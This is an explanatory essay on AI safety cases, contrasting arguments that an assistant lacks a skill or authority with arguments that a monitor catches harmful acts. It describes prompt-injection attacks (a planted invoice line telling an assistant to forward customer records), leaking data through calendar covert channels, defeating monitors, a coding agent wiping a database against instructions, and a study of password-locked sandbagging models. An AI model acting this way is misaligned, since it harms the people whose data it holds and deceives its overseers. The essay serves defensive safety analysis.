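# Safety arguments from absent capabilities and from active monitors

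## Safety cases and two reasons a system may be safe

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades. Since about 2024, researchers and developers have been adapting them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

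Two kinds of argument recur in these newer safety cases. In an argument from absence, the claim is that a harm cannot happen because the system lacks the skill or authority it requires. In an argument from monitoring, the claim is that a harm will not happen because a monitor detects and stops attempts at it. A monitor is a component that examines inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs. The two arguments need different evidence and fail in different ways, but they can support the same conclusion, so someone who reads only the conclusion could easily mistake one for the other.

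### What a safety case contains

Safety cases grew out of accidents. In Britain, the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 led to a licensing law that required a safety case for nuclear sites, according to *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016). After the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that regulation should oblige operators to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). An operator writing a safety case has to show why the result is safe, whereas under a rulebook it shows that it has followed the rules. It is unclear whether safety cases prevent accidents. Sujan and colleagues found that industries had adopted them because the idea looked sensible, without empirical evidence that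 it works.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components of a safety case: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. A safety case starts by assuming that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. A list of good practices the developer followed is therefore not enough, since it describes the developer's conduct but doesn't show what the system will do.

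*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a safety case from claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as "the model cannot perform this harmful task". Evidence, such as test results or an inspection record, establishes facts that bear on the claim. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Large claims are divided into sub-claims until evidence can settle each one.

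A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. A developer claims that it could take a dangerous model offline within seven days, and cites a successful test of its emergency protocol. Even if the test went as reported, the claim would be false if staff would not follow the protocol under pressure. Barrett and colleagues use the word somewhat more broadly, for any specific doubt about the case, and sort defeaters by their target. A rebutting defeater challenges the claim directly, an undermining one the quality of the evidence, and an undercutting one the step from evidence to claim.

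In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby ask safety case writers to search systematically for defeaters and to defeat each one, either by showing on closer analysis that the doubt is unfounded or by changing the system or the case. In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar and Hunter propose a standard form for recording defeaters, so that reviewers of one system can consult the doubts raised about earlier ones.

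### Four categories of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer can make that a system is safe into four categories: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. It illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet (inability), if the robber is in jail (control), or if the robber could steal it but is firmly committed to obeying the law (trustworthiness). It may also be enough for the manager of a reliable security service to vouch that the diamond is safe (deference).

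An inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting: the AI system must be unable to do the harm even if the developer published the model and anyone could remove its restrictions. A control argument can rely on those restrictions. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could do the harm but consistently behaves in a way that rules it out. Deference means accepting the word of AI advisers whose judgement is at least as reliable as that of human decision-makers. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these categories in this order as their systems grow more capable.

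Clymer and colleagues distinguish inability arguments from control arguments by whether the safety claim would still hold if every restriction were removed. If a system is safe because it lacks a skill, the argument is one of inability. If it is safe because it lacks authority, its safety depends on a restriction the developer imposed, so they place the argument under control, where they call it isolation and list it beside monitoring. Unlike either kind of absence, monitoring protects only if something recognises a harmful act when it occurs. A sandbox with no way out, for example, contains a system without having to recognise anything the system does.

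The boundary between these arguments is not always clear. Clymer and colleagues at one point describe isolated systems as acting only through a few "well-monitored channels", so the isolation already relies on a monitor. They also classify unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a trained model, as control, although it aims to remove a capability. Developers would have to keep checking that the knowledge has not come back. If the monitor is itself an AI model, the control argument depends on that model being reliable, which requires a trustworthiness argument about the monitor.

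### Skill and authority

Much confusion about absent capabilities comes from the word "capability". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical definition, under which a system has a capability to do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, counts executing code and altering an agent's permissions as capabilities, though no model can do either until someone connects it to a machine that allows it. Both uses fit a broad sense of capability, anything that lets a system bring about an effect, which can usefully be divided into skill and authority. Skill is a model's know-how. Authority is the set of effects a system can cause in its setting, directly or through others, using the tools, credentials and connections it holds.

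A developer might claim that a model lacks a dangerous skill, such as writing a working exploit (a program that uses a software flaw to break into a system). Nobody can yet confirm this by inspecting the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so the developer has to test the model. In the procedure that Clymer and colleagues describe, a red team (testers who play the attacker) works out how someone could do harm with the model and designs safe proxy tasks that such an attacker would have to manage, such as identifying weaknesses in a login system. The developer then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on human demonstrations of those tasks and checks whether it still fails. Failure alone does not show that the model lacks the skill, so the developer must also argue that the extra training would have brought out the skill if it was there, that the model was not underperforming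 on purpose, and that the red team was about as inventive as real attackers will be.

A system may have a skill but lack the authority to use it. Language models can write emails, but an assistant can send one only if its operator has connected it to an email system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, gives this example of a system that cannot use its skill because it lacks access to the necessary infrastructure. Evidence that a system lacks such access comes from inspecting its setting, including its tools, credentials and network rules. Testing how well it writes emails adds no evidence about its access.

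However, inspection has to cover more than the assistant's own permissions. In Nicol's *Permity* (2026), a discussion on a computer-security mailing list, Alan Karp gives the example of a web page stored in a file that only the administrator and the web server may read. A visitor has no permission to open the file but has the authority to see its contents, because the server reads it and displays it to anyone who asks. Karp adds that authority can change while permission stays the same, because authority depends on how the intermediate program, here the server, behaves. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) traces the distinction to the doctoral thesis of the computer scientist Mark Miller.

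Some authors use "authority" for what a system's owner has approved. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), for example, a research agent may be able to construct a valid order to a broker even though the limits on its authority prohibit placing it. Under the definition in terms of effects, whether the agent has the authority to trade depends on what enforces the prohibition. The agent lacks that authority if a component outside the model blocks the order, but has it if the only obstacle is an instruction the agent could disregard. In the second case, any argument that the agent will not use its authority is an argument about trustworthiness.

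A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its skills but none of the authority it had in its old setting. A vendor can also replace the model inside a product, changing the product's skills overnight while its tools and credentials stay the same. Lee and colleagues list such updates, which may come without notice, among the reasons older safety-case methods fit AI poorly.

The difference between missing skill and missing authority also affects how strongly an absence supports a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI safety cases tend to present a system as safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it at deployment. They write that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that tests are only one step in the argument. This objection is serious for claims of missing skill, which usually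 rest on tests of a finished model, but much weaker for claims of missing authority, because withholding a tool is itself an engineering decision.

### An office assistant in two versions

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads customer records, drafts documents and answers questions. It must never send customer data outside the company. In version A, the assistant has no tool for sending messages. In version B, it has an email tool, and a monitor checks each message before it leaves. Both versions use the same model, which is clearly able to put a customer's address into an email, so an inability argument would not work. The safety argument for version A relies on missing authority, while the argument for version B relies on monitoring. The company might well prefer version B because an assistant that can write to customers is more useful. Clymer and colleagues make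 the general point that most cognitive work requires interacting with the world, which isolation prevents.

Both versions share the top claim that the assistant, as used at this company, does not send customer data outside the company, but their sub-claims differ.

| Version | Sub-claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A | None of the assistant's tools, credentials or connections carries data out of the company | Inspection of the tool list, credentials and network rules |
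| A | No service that the assistant can call or write to sends data out on its behalf | A survey of those services and of what each does with its input |
| A | Nobody opens such a route while the safety case is in force | Records of changes, repeated inspection |
| B | Every message passes through the monitor before it leaves | Inspection of the mail system, attempts to get around the monitor |
| B | The monitor recognises customer data, even in disguise | Tests with messages that a red team wrote to fool it |
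| B | A message that the monitor rejects does not go out | Tests of the blocking step, including what happens when the monitor crashes |
| B | The assistant has no route out except the email tool, and nobody opens one | The same inspections as for version A |

The last row matters because the monitor watches only one exit, so version B needs an argument from absence for all the others. That makes its safety case longer and harder to establish. Barrett and colleagues worked through a fragment of a safety case with seven necessary components and found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). The calculation treats the components as independent, so the exact figure is only a rough guide, but adding necessary components does raise the confidence needed in each.

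Clymer and colleagues distinguish monitors that block an action before it takes effect from those that let it happen and then shut the system down. Nobody can reliably recall an email once it has reached its recipient, so only a monitor that blocks the email before it is sent can support the top claim.

Gohar and Hunter name overly strict claims as one source of defeaters. The word "never" exposes version B to this one, because its evidence is the share of test messages that the monitor caught, which supports "rarely" at best. Barrett and colleagues describe the resulting choice between keeping the strong claim with less confidence and claiming, with more confidence, only that the probability of harm stays below some figure. Version A can aim at "never", but a single forgotten route makes its claim false. For example, if the assistant can save files to a shared folder that synchronises with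 a supplier's computers, customer data may reach the supplier every night even though the tool list is accurate.

### Who might cause the harm

An employee who wants to take the customer list to a new job might ask the assistant to mail it to a private address. Version A cannot comply, but the employee could have the assistant compile the list and then mail it themselves. The top claim would still be true, because the assistant sent nothing. A company worried about this kind of leak needs a wider claim.

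An outsider could manipulate the assistant without logging in, by planting instructions in something it reads. For example, a line in a supplier's invoice could instruct the assistant to forward customer records to a certain address. This is possible because user requests, documents and tool results all enter one planning channel with equal influence, as *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) describes, although an explicit user request and a passage in a document deserve different degrees of trust.

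The remaining possibility is the system itself, which can cause harm without any hostile aim. *The Loss of Control Playbook* mentions a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The most extreme outcome is loss of human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses misalignment, where a system's goals conflict with those of the people responsible for it, as a factor that makes this outcome more likely. Experts disagree widely about how likely it is.

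Which of the three is at work makes little difference for version A, provided the inspection was thorough. Neither a careless assistant nor a scheming one can use a tool that isn't there, though a more resourceful adversary is more likely to find a route that the inspectors overlooked. The difference matters much more for version B, because a monitor that catches nearly every accidental disclosure may catch far fewer messages from someone who has studied how it works. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues begin a control argument by stating which users and which models it treats as untrustworthy, and then assume that these pursue the best strategy available to them. If version B's safety case counts only the staff as possible adversaries, its tests don't show how the monitor would perform against an assistant that was itself looking for gaps.

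## Authority the system was never given

An argument from missing authority is that a system cannot cause a certain harm because no sequence of actions available to it in its setting leads to that harm. For version A of the office assistant, the argument starts from a complete list of the operations the assistant can perform, including whatever other programs do in response. The next step is to show that no combination of those operations carries customer data out of the company. The argument doesn't depend on the model's aims or skill, so it would still hold for a different model if the list of operations stayed the same.

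### Rushby's condition

Computer security has long used this kind of reasoning. A security kernel is a small component that controls every access to protected data, so the rest of the software can misbehave without breaking the security policy. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether the same structure could guarantee other properties, and concluded that it can rule out certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it must not do.

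Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, gives Rushby's condition in one line:

`∀α ∈ op*: P(α)`

Here `op` is the set of available operations inside or outside the kernel, and `op*` is the set of all finite sequences of them. P is the safety property, and the formula requires it to hold after every sequence α.

The argument therefore needs no assumption about the untrusted software. Whatever that software does, through a bug, malice or chance, is some sequence of operations, and the formula covers every such sequence. To prove the formula, it is enough to show that P holds at the start and that each operation preserves it. By induction on the length of the sequence, P then holds after any sequence. The work grows with the number of distinct operations and doesn't depend on the size of the untrusted program, which is a considerable advantage when the program is a model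 with billions of weights that nobody can read.

A kernel can enforce a property only if the property can be expressed in variables the kernel controls and nothing outside the kernel can make it false. A mail gateway controls the addresses on outgoing messages, so it can guarantee that no message goes to an outside address, but it has no variable for what a recipient does next. If the company's network offers a second way to send mail, the gateway's guarantee covers only the mail that passes through it.

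This method cannot prevent faults of omission. A kernel can withhold or refuse operations, but it cannot make other software request the right one. It could guarantee that an assistant never mails out customer records, but not that the assistant tells a customer about a product recall. Taking authority away can even cause harm by omission, since an assistant that cannot send messages cannot raise an alarm.

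### The traffic-light kernel

Ammann applied the condition to a traffic-light controller, which is a larger program than one might expect. Its source code can exceed 10 megabytes, and it takes input from road sensors, a network, a front panel and emergency vehicles. Instead of verifying all of this, Ammann puts the lights behind a kernel with seven operations, such as turning the light for one direction green. The rest of the controller can change a light only by calling one of them. The property P has four parts:

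- **P1.** In normal operation and in automatic flashing, at least one light in every pair of conflicting directions is red.
- **P2.** A light leaves red only after each conflicting direction has been red for its set clearance time.
- **P3.** In normal operation, a light leaves yellow only after its set yellow time, which is at least 3 seconds.
- **P4.** After an error, the lights stay in a start-up flashing mode for a set minimum period of 6 to 16 seconds.

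P1 is an invariant of the kernel's own variables, which no outside code can write to. For each of the other three rules, Ammann takes an arbitrary sequence of calls and asks which operations could break the rule if called last. For example, only the operation that turns a light red can end a yellow, and the kernel refuses that call until the yellow time has passed, so P3 holds after every sequence.

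Traffic engineers also set a minimum time for a light to stay green, but Ammann deliberately left this rule out of the kernel. A light that turns yellow too early is a nuisance but does not cause a collision, and an approaching ambulance may need the light to change early. Since the rest of the software cannot override a rule in the kernel, only rules without legitimate exceptions belong there.

Ammann's kernel would block an error in an earlier published program, a traffic-light controller in Ada that Leveson, Cha and Shimeall had analysed. The program starts with east-west traffic on green. It turns that light yellow, waits, turns it red and gives north-south traffic a green. Later it turns the north-south light from green straight to red, so those drivers never see a yellow. If the program had to go through the kernel, the call to turn the north-south light red would fail because that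 light is not yellow. Leveson and colleagues found the flaw by analysing the code, with a method that does not guarantee finding every flaw, whereas the kernel would stop every violation of P, including those nobody had thought of. Like a monitor, the kernel checks calls as they arrive, but it only compares a clock with a few stored values, which requires no judgement.

The guarantee covers only the kernel's variables, which describe commands to the lights. A short circuit can switch on two conflicting greens even when the controller has issued only safe commands. Traffic lights therefore also contain a separate hardware unit that watches the signals and forces the lights into flashing when they conflict. But this unit applies the same lower limit of 2.6 seconds to every intersection. Where an engineer has set 4 seconds of yellow and 2 of clearance, it would accept a total of 5 seconds, which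 the kernel would reject. Ammann recommends keeping both the kernel and the hardware unit.

Ammann's proofs are informal sketches about a specification, but the formal checks still exposed a missing assumption that no direction conflicts with itself. If one did, its light could never leave red. The translation from specification to code also needs checking. In the Ada excerpt that Ammann prints, the lists of values for two types are swapped. A compiler would reject that error, but subtler ones could survive.

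### References that a program cannot forge

A kernel has to keep track of which operations each program may use. Dennis and Van Horn (1965), in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, proposed giving each computation a list of capabilities. Each capability points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and indicates what the computation may do with it, such as read it or write to it. The computation refers to a capability by its position in the list and the system looks up the rest, so the computation never handles the pointer itself. It can supply any number, but a number with no entry in the list gives it no access to any object.

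"Capability" here has a narrower meaning than anything that lets a system bring about an effect. It means what is usually called an object capability, which is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a thing and carries the right to use it. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) explains that the reference is unforgeable because even a program that knows an object's memory address cannot turn the address into a working reference, and has to receive one from a program that holds it. Between machines, Miller's design represents the reference by a random number too large to guess, so anyone who learns the number gains access. This variant needs care around language models, because a model that reads an access key in a document has, in effect, been given the key.

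Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* uses a "nearly true story" to illustrate the benefit of combining a resource's name with the right to use it. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, had a compiler that recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed that name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing data.

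Hardy notes that the code for debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone added the licence. The compiler then had two sources of authority, its user and its licence, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given write. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and at one point the conditions for opening a file included fourteen logical operators. With object capabilities, the user would pass the compiler a reference to the output file, and the compiler would hold a separate reference to the statistics file. A user without a reference to the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

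The compiler's licence was a case of ambient authority, which a program can use without presenting a particular reference. A programming library's documentation on Docs.rs defines it as any interaction with the outside world "that isn't represented by a handle". Ambient authority undermines an argument from absence because it isn't on any list an inspector could check. If the office assistant runs under an employee's account, it may be able to do everything the account can do, whatever its tool list contains.

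*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) traces the confusion to access control lists, the more common arrangement, in which each resource carries a list of its permitted users. Programs then refer to resources by name and pass the name separately from the right to use the resource. In an object-capability system, a program can give one program a reference to another only if it already holds references to both. Exchanging references therefore cannot connect two groups of objects that had no path between them, and an inspector can establish confinement by checking that no such path exists. If there is a path, rights may spread along it later.

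### Permission, authority and a calendar

The paths are hard to find because they run through other programs. Authority depends on how those programs behave as well as on permissions, as with the web server that displays a file its visitors aren't allowed to open.

Suppose that version A of the office assistant, which has no email tool, can create calendar entries. It passes a title, a description and a list of guests to the calendar service, which emails an invitation to each guest, including guests at other companies. Although the assistant has permission only to use the calendar, its authority extends to sending text of its choice to any email address. The claim that version A cannot send customer data outside the company is therefore false, even though the tool list is accurate and every program works as intended. The survey of connected services should have revealed this, since the calendar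 sends data out on the assistant's behalf.

The company could remove the calendar tool or offer a narrower one. Miller treats restricted access to an object as full access to a different object with the restriction built in. Here, the assistant would receive a calendar tool that accepts only guests from the staff directory. Because this tool controls the guest list, Rushby's condition can apply to the claim that no invitation the assistant creates goes to an outside address. It cannot apply to the broader claim that no customer data leaves the company this way, since a colleague's calendar may copy its entries to a private phone. Even the narrower claim fails if the assistant can edit the staff directory, because it could add an outsider and then invite them.

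An analysis based on permissions alone treats every program as potentially hostile. Miller notes that such an analysis can give a reliable "no" or a "maybe". With the full calendar tool, version A gets a "maybe". Returning to "no" requires evidence about how one particular program behaves. A safety case can reasonably rely on such evidence when the program is short, fixed code that checks addresses against a directory, because such code is far easier to verify than a model.

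Miller's analysis also leaves out covert channels, in which a program sends information through something not designed for communication. If outsiders can see when employees are busy, the assistant could encode a phone number in meeting times. A careless assistant would be very unlikely to do this by accident, but one trying to leak data might. A safety case that names the assistant as a possible adversary would have to address such channels or narrow its claim.

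### The proofs about seL4

The best-known attempt to verify this kind of protection down to the code is seL4, a microkernel (the core of an operating system, reduced to a few functions) that controls access through object capabilities. In 2009, Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that its C code behaves as its specification requires. Sewell and colleagues built on this in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011) to prove integrity, which means that a program can change only what the access policy allows, and authority confinement, which means that it cannot acquire access beyond that policy. Both properties hold for any program running on the kernel, as Rushby's condition requires.

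They also assume that the capabilities that programs hold at the start fit the policy, and that the policy treats programs that can pass capabilities to each other as a single unit. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code were correct. Later work checked the compiled program for some processors, so the proof no longer depends on the compiler there. Devices that write to memory directly could bypass the kernel, so the system's designers have to prevent that separately.

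If the company ran version A on seL4, these results would support the claim that the assistant cannot tamper with the mail program. They would not rule out messages sent by the calendar service, which is authorized to email its guests.

### AI agents with restricted authority

Researchers have started to apply these ideas to AI agents, partly in response to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a short program for each step instead of calling its tools directly. The program is written in a restricted form of the language Scala, whose compiler tracks which object capabilities each piece of code can use and rejects unsafe code before it runs.

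Secret files reach the agent's code inside a wrapper. The code may apply a function to the contents only if the compiler can verify that it has no side effects, and the result comes back wrapped. The compiler accepts a function that converts a secret key to capital letters but rejects one that also writes the key to an ordinary file, because the second function's type shows that it uses the file. To summarise a secret report, the code can pass the wrapped text to a second, trusted model, which returns a wrapped summary. The user can read the summary in a terminal, while the main model receives only a row of asterisks. Odersky and colleagues assume that the main model may be cooperating fully with an attacker. They trust the compiler, the capability library, the software that runs the code and the second model.

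They tested their implementation, TACIT, on a software project that contained secret keys and documents. With the wrapper on, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 leaked a secret in 131 trials each. Of these, 120 involved planted instructions. They are weak evidence that the wrapper works, because without it Sonnet leaked nothing in them and MiniMax leaked in only three. The other 11 trials, in which the user asked for the secrets outright or under a pretext, are stronger evidence, because without the wrapper Sonnet gave secrets away in two and MiniMax in eight. Eleven is a small number, but the case for TACIT depends mainly on the rules of the language, and the trials were meant to find holes in the implementation.

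Code could still leak a little of a secret if its running time depends on the secret's contents. The compiler doesn't check programs that the agent launches outside Scala, so only a list of permitted commands restricts them. Odersky and colleagues also tested TACIT on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents carry out banking, travel and office tasks while tool results contain planted instructions. TACIT blocked all but one of the attacks.

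*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which also has a model write a program. That model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted material. A second model, which has no tools, extracts items such as addresses from emails and web pages. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks the value against rules before a tool uses it. A planted instruction may still corrupt a value, but it cannot add a step to the program.

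Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that CaMeL's advantage is its program, which ordinary security analysis can examine. They add that the approach requires tools with a clear meaning, so it doesn't suit an agent that works through clicks and keystrokes. Odersky and colleagues argue that CaMeL loses track of a value's origin once the value enters a model's conversation as plain text, a problem their wrapper avoids.

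A simpler approach is to show the agent fewer tools. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes Risk-Aware Causal Gating, in which a program outside the model chooses the visible tools at each step. A tool that sends, deletes or pays appears only if it lies on a path to the goal and a trusted step has established the necessary approval, such as a confirmed recipient. Iyer and Babu tested gating with a scripted agent that obeys every planted instruction it has the tools to carry out. Every attack succeeded when the agent could see all 100 tools, and none succeeded under gating. When seven hosted language models replaced the script, they also made no forbidden call in 240 trials each, whereas a filter that ignored risk let through a quarter of the attacks.

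These results follow almost directly from the set-up. An agent cannot call a tool that the surrounding software withholds, and Iyer and Babu wrote exactly a quarter of the test tasks to contain a dangerous shortcut. In a more informative experiment, planted text could forge the approvals, and a quarter of the attacks succeeded even under gating. The protection therefore depends on what counts as an approval, and some of the conditions look weak. In their list of tools, for example, reading an email establishes approval for deleting it.

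Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, tried a similar idea on OpenClaw, a widely used open-source program for running agents. OpenClaw offered 15 tools to a session that summarised a document and used only one. Their system, AgentWarden, cut the number to four. On AgentDojo, however, it lowered the attack success rate only from 90.3% to 88.9%. Sidik and Rokach explain that the planted instructions arrive in tool outputs, whereas AgentWarden governs tool calls. But an attack that moves money also has to end in a tool call. A likelier explanation is that many attacks needed only tools that the legitimate tasks also needed. In the banking tasks, the attack success rate stayed at 92.4%, and a planted instruction to pay the wrong account needs only the ordinary payment tool.

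All four designs cost few completed tasks in the published tests, though the tests differ too much for a ranking.

| Design | Test | Completed without it | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT, with MiniMax M2.5 | Airline customer service (τ²-bench) | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| TACIT, with MiniMax M2.5 | Retail customer service (τ²-bench) | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| TACIT, with MiniMax M2.5 | Software repairs (SWE-bench Lite) | 43.3% | 41.7% |
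| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 84% | 77% |
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating | 182 tasks by its designers | 100% | 100%, or 89% when badly tuned |
| AgentWarden | AgentDojo, without attacks | 90.7% | 89.7% |

Odersky and colleagues found small gains in customer service with all three models they tried, which they attribute to the clearer structure of the data and the compiler's error messages. The loss on software repairs was five of 300 problems.

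The perfect score for gating is weak evidence, since every other filter that Iyer and Babu compared also completed all the tasks. Withholding tools can also make tasks fail, as in the drop to 89%. Their planner scores each path by its number of steps plus a penalty λ times its risk, where an irreversible tool counts as 4. It chooses a safe path that is k steps longer when λ exceeds k/4, so with λ at 0.5 it accepts a detour of only about two steps. If the safe path is longer than that, the planner picks the dangerous shortcut, the gate withholds the tool, and the task fails.

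None of these figures measures how much usefulness version A loses, because all four designs still let the agent act on the outside world when a task calls for it. Version A fails every task that ends with a message to a customer.

### Do useful agents need broad authority?

Christodorescu and colleagues explain why operators find it hard to withhold authority from an agent. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent receives requests in ordinary language, and the right permissions depend on each request. If a user asks it to comment on an issue in a software project, it needs to write only in that issue's comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, it no longer needs to write anything. Nobody can list the right permissions for every request in advance, and software that infers them from the conversation may also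 be reading an attacker's text. Operators can avoid this difficulty by granting broad authority from the start.

An agent that needs many kinds of authority over a year may need very few for the task at hand. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro point out in *The Structure of Authority* that least authority by definition includes enough to get the job done, and that people have to provide it in the right amount and at the right time. The safety argument therefore depends on who decides what to grant. If the model can obtain any permission by asking, it already has the corresponding authority, and the argument from absence fails.

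*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) proposes that a language model draft a short-lived grant of authority for each task and that a fixed program decide whether to accept it. The grant can be narrower than what the user authorised, but not broader. Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDF files and report the result in a named code repository, but hidden text in one file names an attacker's repository instead. If the model drafts a grant for the attacker's repository, the program refuses it because the user did not select that repository.

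In a replay of 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing benchmarks, the checker accepted nothing unsafe, and its grants covered all 3,813 harmless actions in a separate test. Much of the safety came from keeping sources separate. When the researchers treated user requests, workflow instructions, tool definitions and tool results as one trusted source, the checker accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. They have not yet tested the system against live attacks or attackers who adapt to it.

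The objection still applies where a useful act and a harmful one require the same authority. An assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts must be able to mail account data to customers. A narrow tool could restrict each message to the customer's address on file, and an argument from absence would then cover every other destination. But the message could still contain another customer's data. Checking the address can't rule that out because it depends on what the text means, so for that part of the claim the company needs a monitor or a person to read the message before it goes out.

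## Skills the model does not have

Withholding tools from a model doesn't help when the harm lies in the text it writes. A chatbot without tools can still explain to an attacker how to break into a power company's computers if it has the necessary knowledge. Its developer may be able to argue that it lacks this knowledge. Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument, and it has to hold even with every safeguard removed.

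Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out such an argument for cyberattacks. They belong to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* adds that anyone who cites test results to show that a system is safe is already making this argument implicitly. In outline, it has four premises:

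1. The developer has identified the attacks that matter, and checking the easiest of them is enough.
2. A model that could help with those attacks would do well on certain test tasks.
3. The model did badly on the tasks.
4. Nobody could have got a much better performance out of it.

### From an attack to a test task

The template describes each attack by who carries it out, how, and against what. In its main example, someone without technical training uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Goemans and colleagues look at the least demanding attacks because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

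One objection is that governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer's list may have gaps. Goemans and colleagues reply that developers can write the list with the national cybersecurity authorities. The ranking by difficulty seems less reliable than the list, since language models are sometimes good at things people find hard and bad at things people find easy.

Tests of known attacks also leave out new kinds of attack, so the template calls for the developer to watch for these after release, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline if necessary. Even this argument from absence therefore includes some monitoring. Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters for that part: a new attack may do its damage before anyone notices, and a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its product. A developer that has published the weights cannot withdraw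 the model at all.

The test tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. One set tests whether it can discover weaknesses and another whether it can exploit them. To choose the pass mark, the developer needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks using only internet search.

These tasks may be poor proxies for real attacks. A developer eager to release a model gains by choosing tasks the model is bad at. Scores on separate tasks may not reflect what several skills can achieve together, and volunteers in a study may try less hard than criminals would. Goemans and colleagues recommend outside validation of the tasks and experiments with people of known skill. These checks would reveal a badly chosen test, but they can't establish that a successful attack requires a good score on it.

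### Getting the best out of a model

A model's score depends heavily on how testers use the model. Goemans and colleagues want testers to improve their prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, build software that lets it work in many steps, and fine-tune it on relevant examples. They say testers should stop only when further effort brings little improvement. This work is called elicitation, and developers have sometimes neglected it. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, says in the published history of its safety policy that some evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. The company thought the tests had probably not missed much.

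Even careful testers may get less out of a model than an attacker does. A state may train the model on its private collection of software flaws, and someone may invent better tools after the tests. The template addresses this by setting the pass mark well below the dangerous level, so that a moderate improvement does not make the model dangerous. This works only if the margin is larger than the improvement, and nobody can measure the improvement in advance.

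A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely in the models of the time. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, late 2025) cites studies in which frontier models behaved differently during evaluations and imitated weaker systems.

Taylor and colleagues tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Two sandbagged by doing worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as a fondness for double negatives. A second team, which was not allowed to train the models, spent up to 160 person-hours examining them and classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless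 ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

However, training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the second team still struggled to tell which models were sandbagging. But an inability argument needs only a model's best score, regardless of why its earlier score was lower.

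The remedy requires a correct answer to the kind of task on which the model may be sandbagging, because demonstrations from other tasks did not restore performance. Taylor and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers, which open-ended work often lacks. They warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one whose sandbagging emerged from its own goals.

### Why testers have to infer a missing skill

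An inspector can check a system's authority because people granted it one tool and one credential at a time, but a model's skills emerge from training, and no list of them exists.

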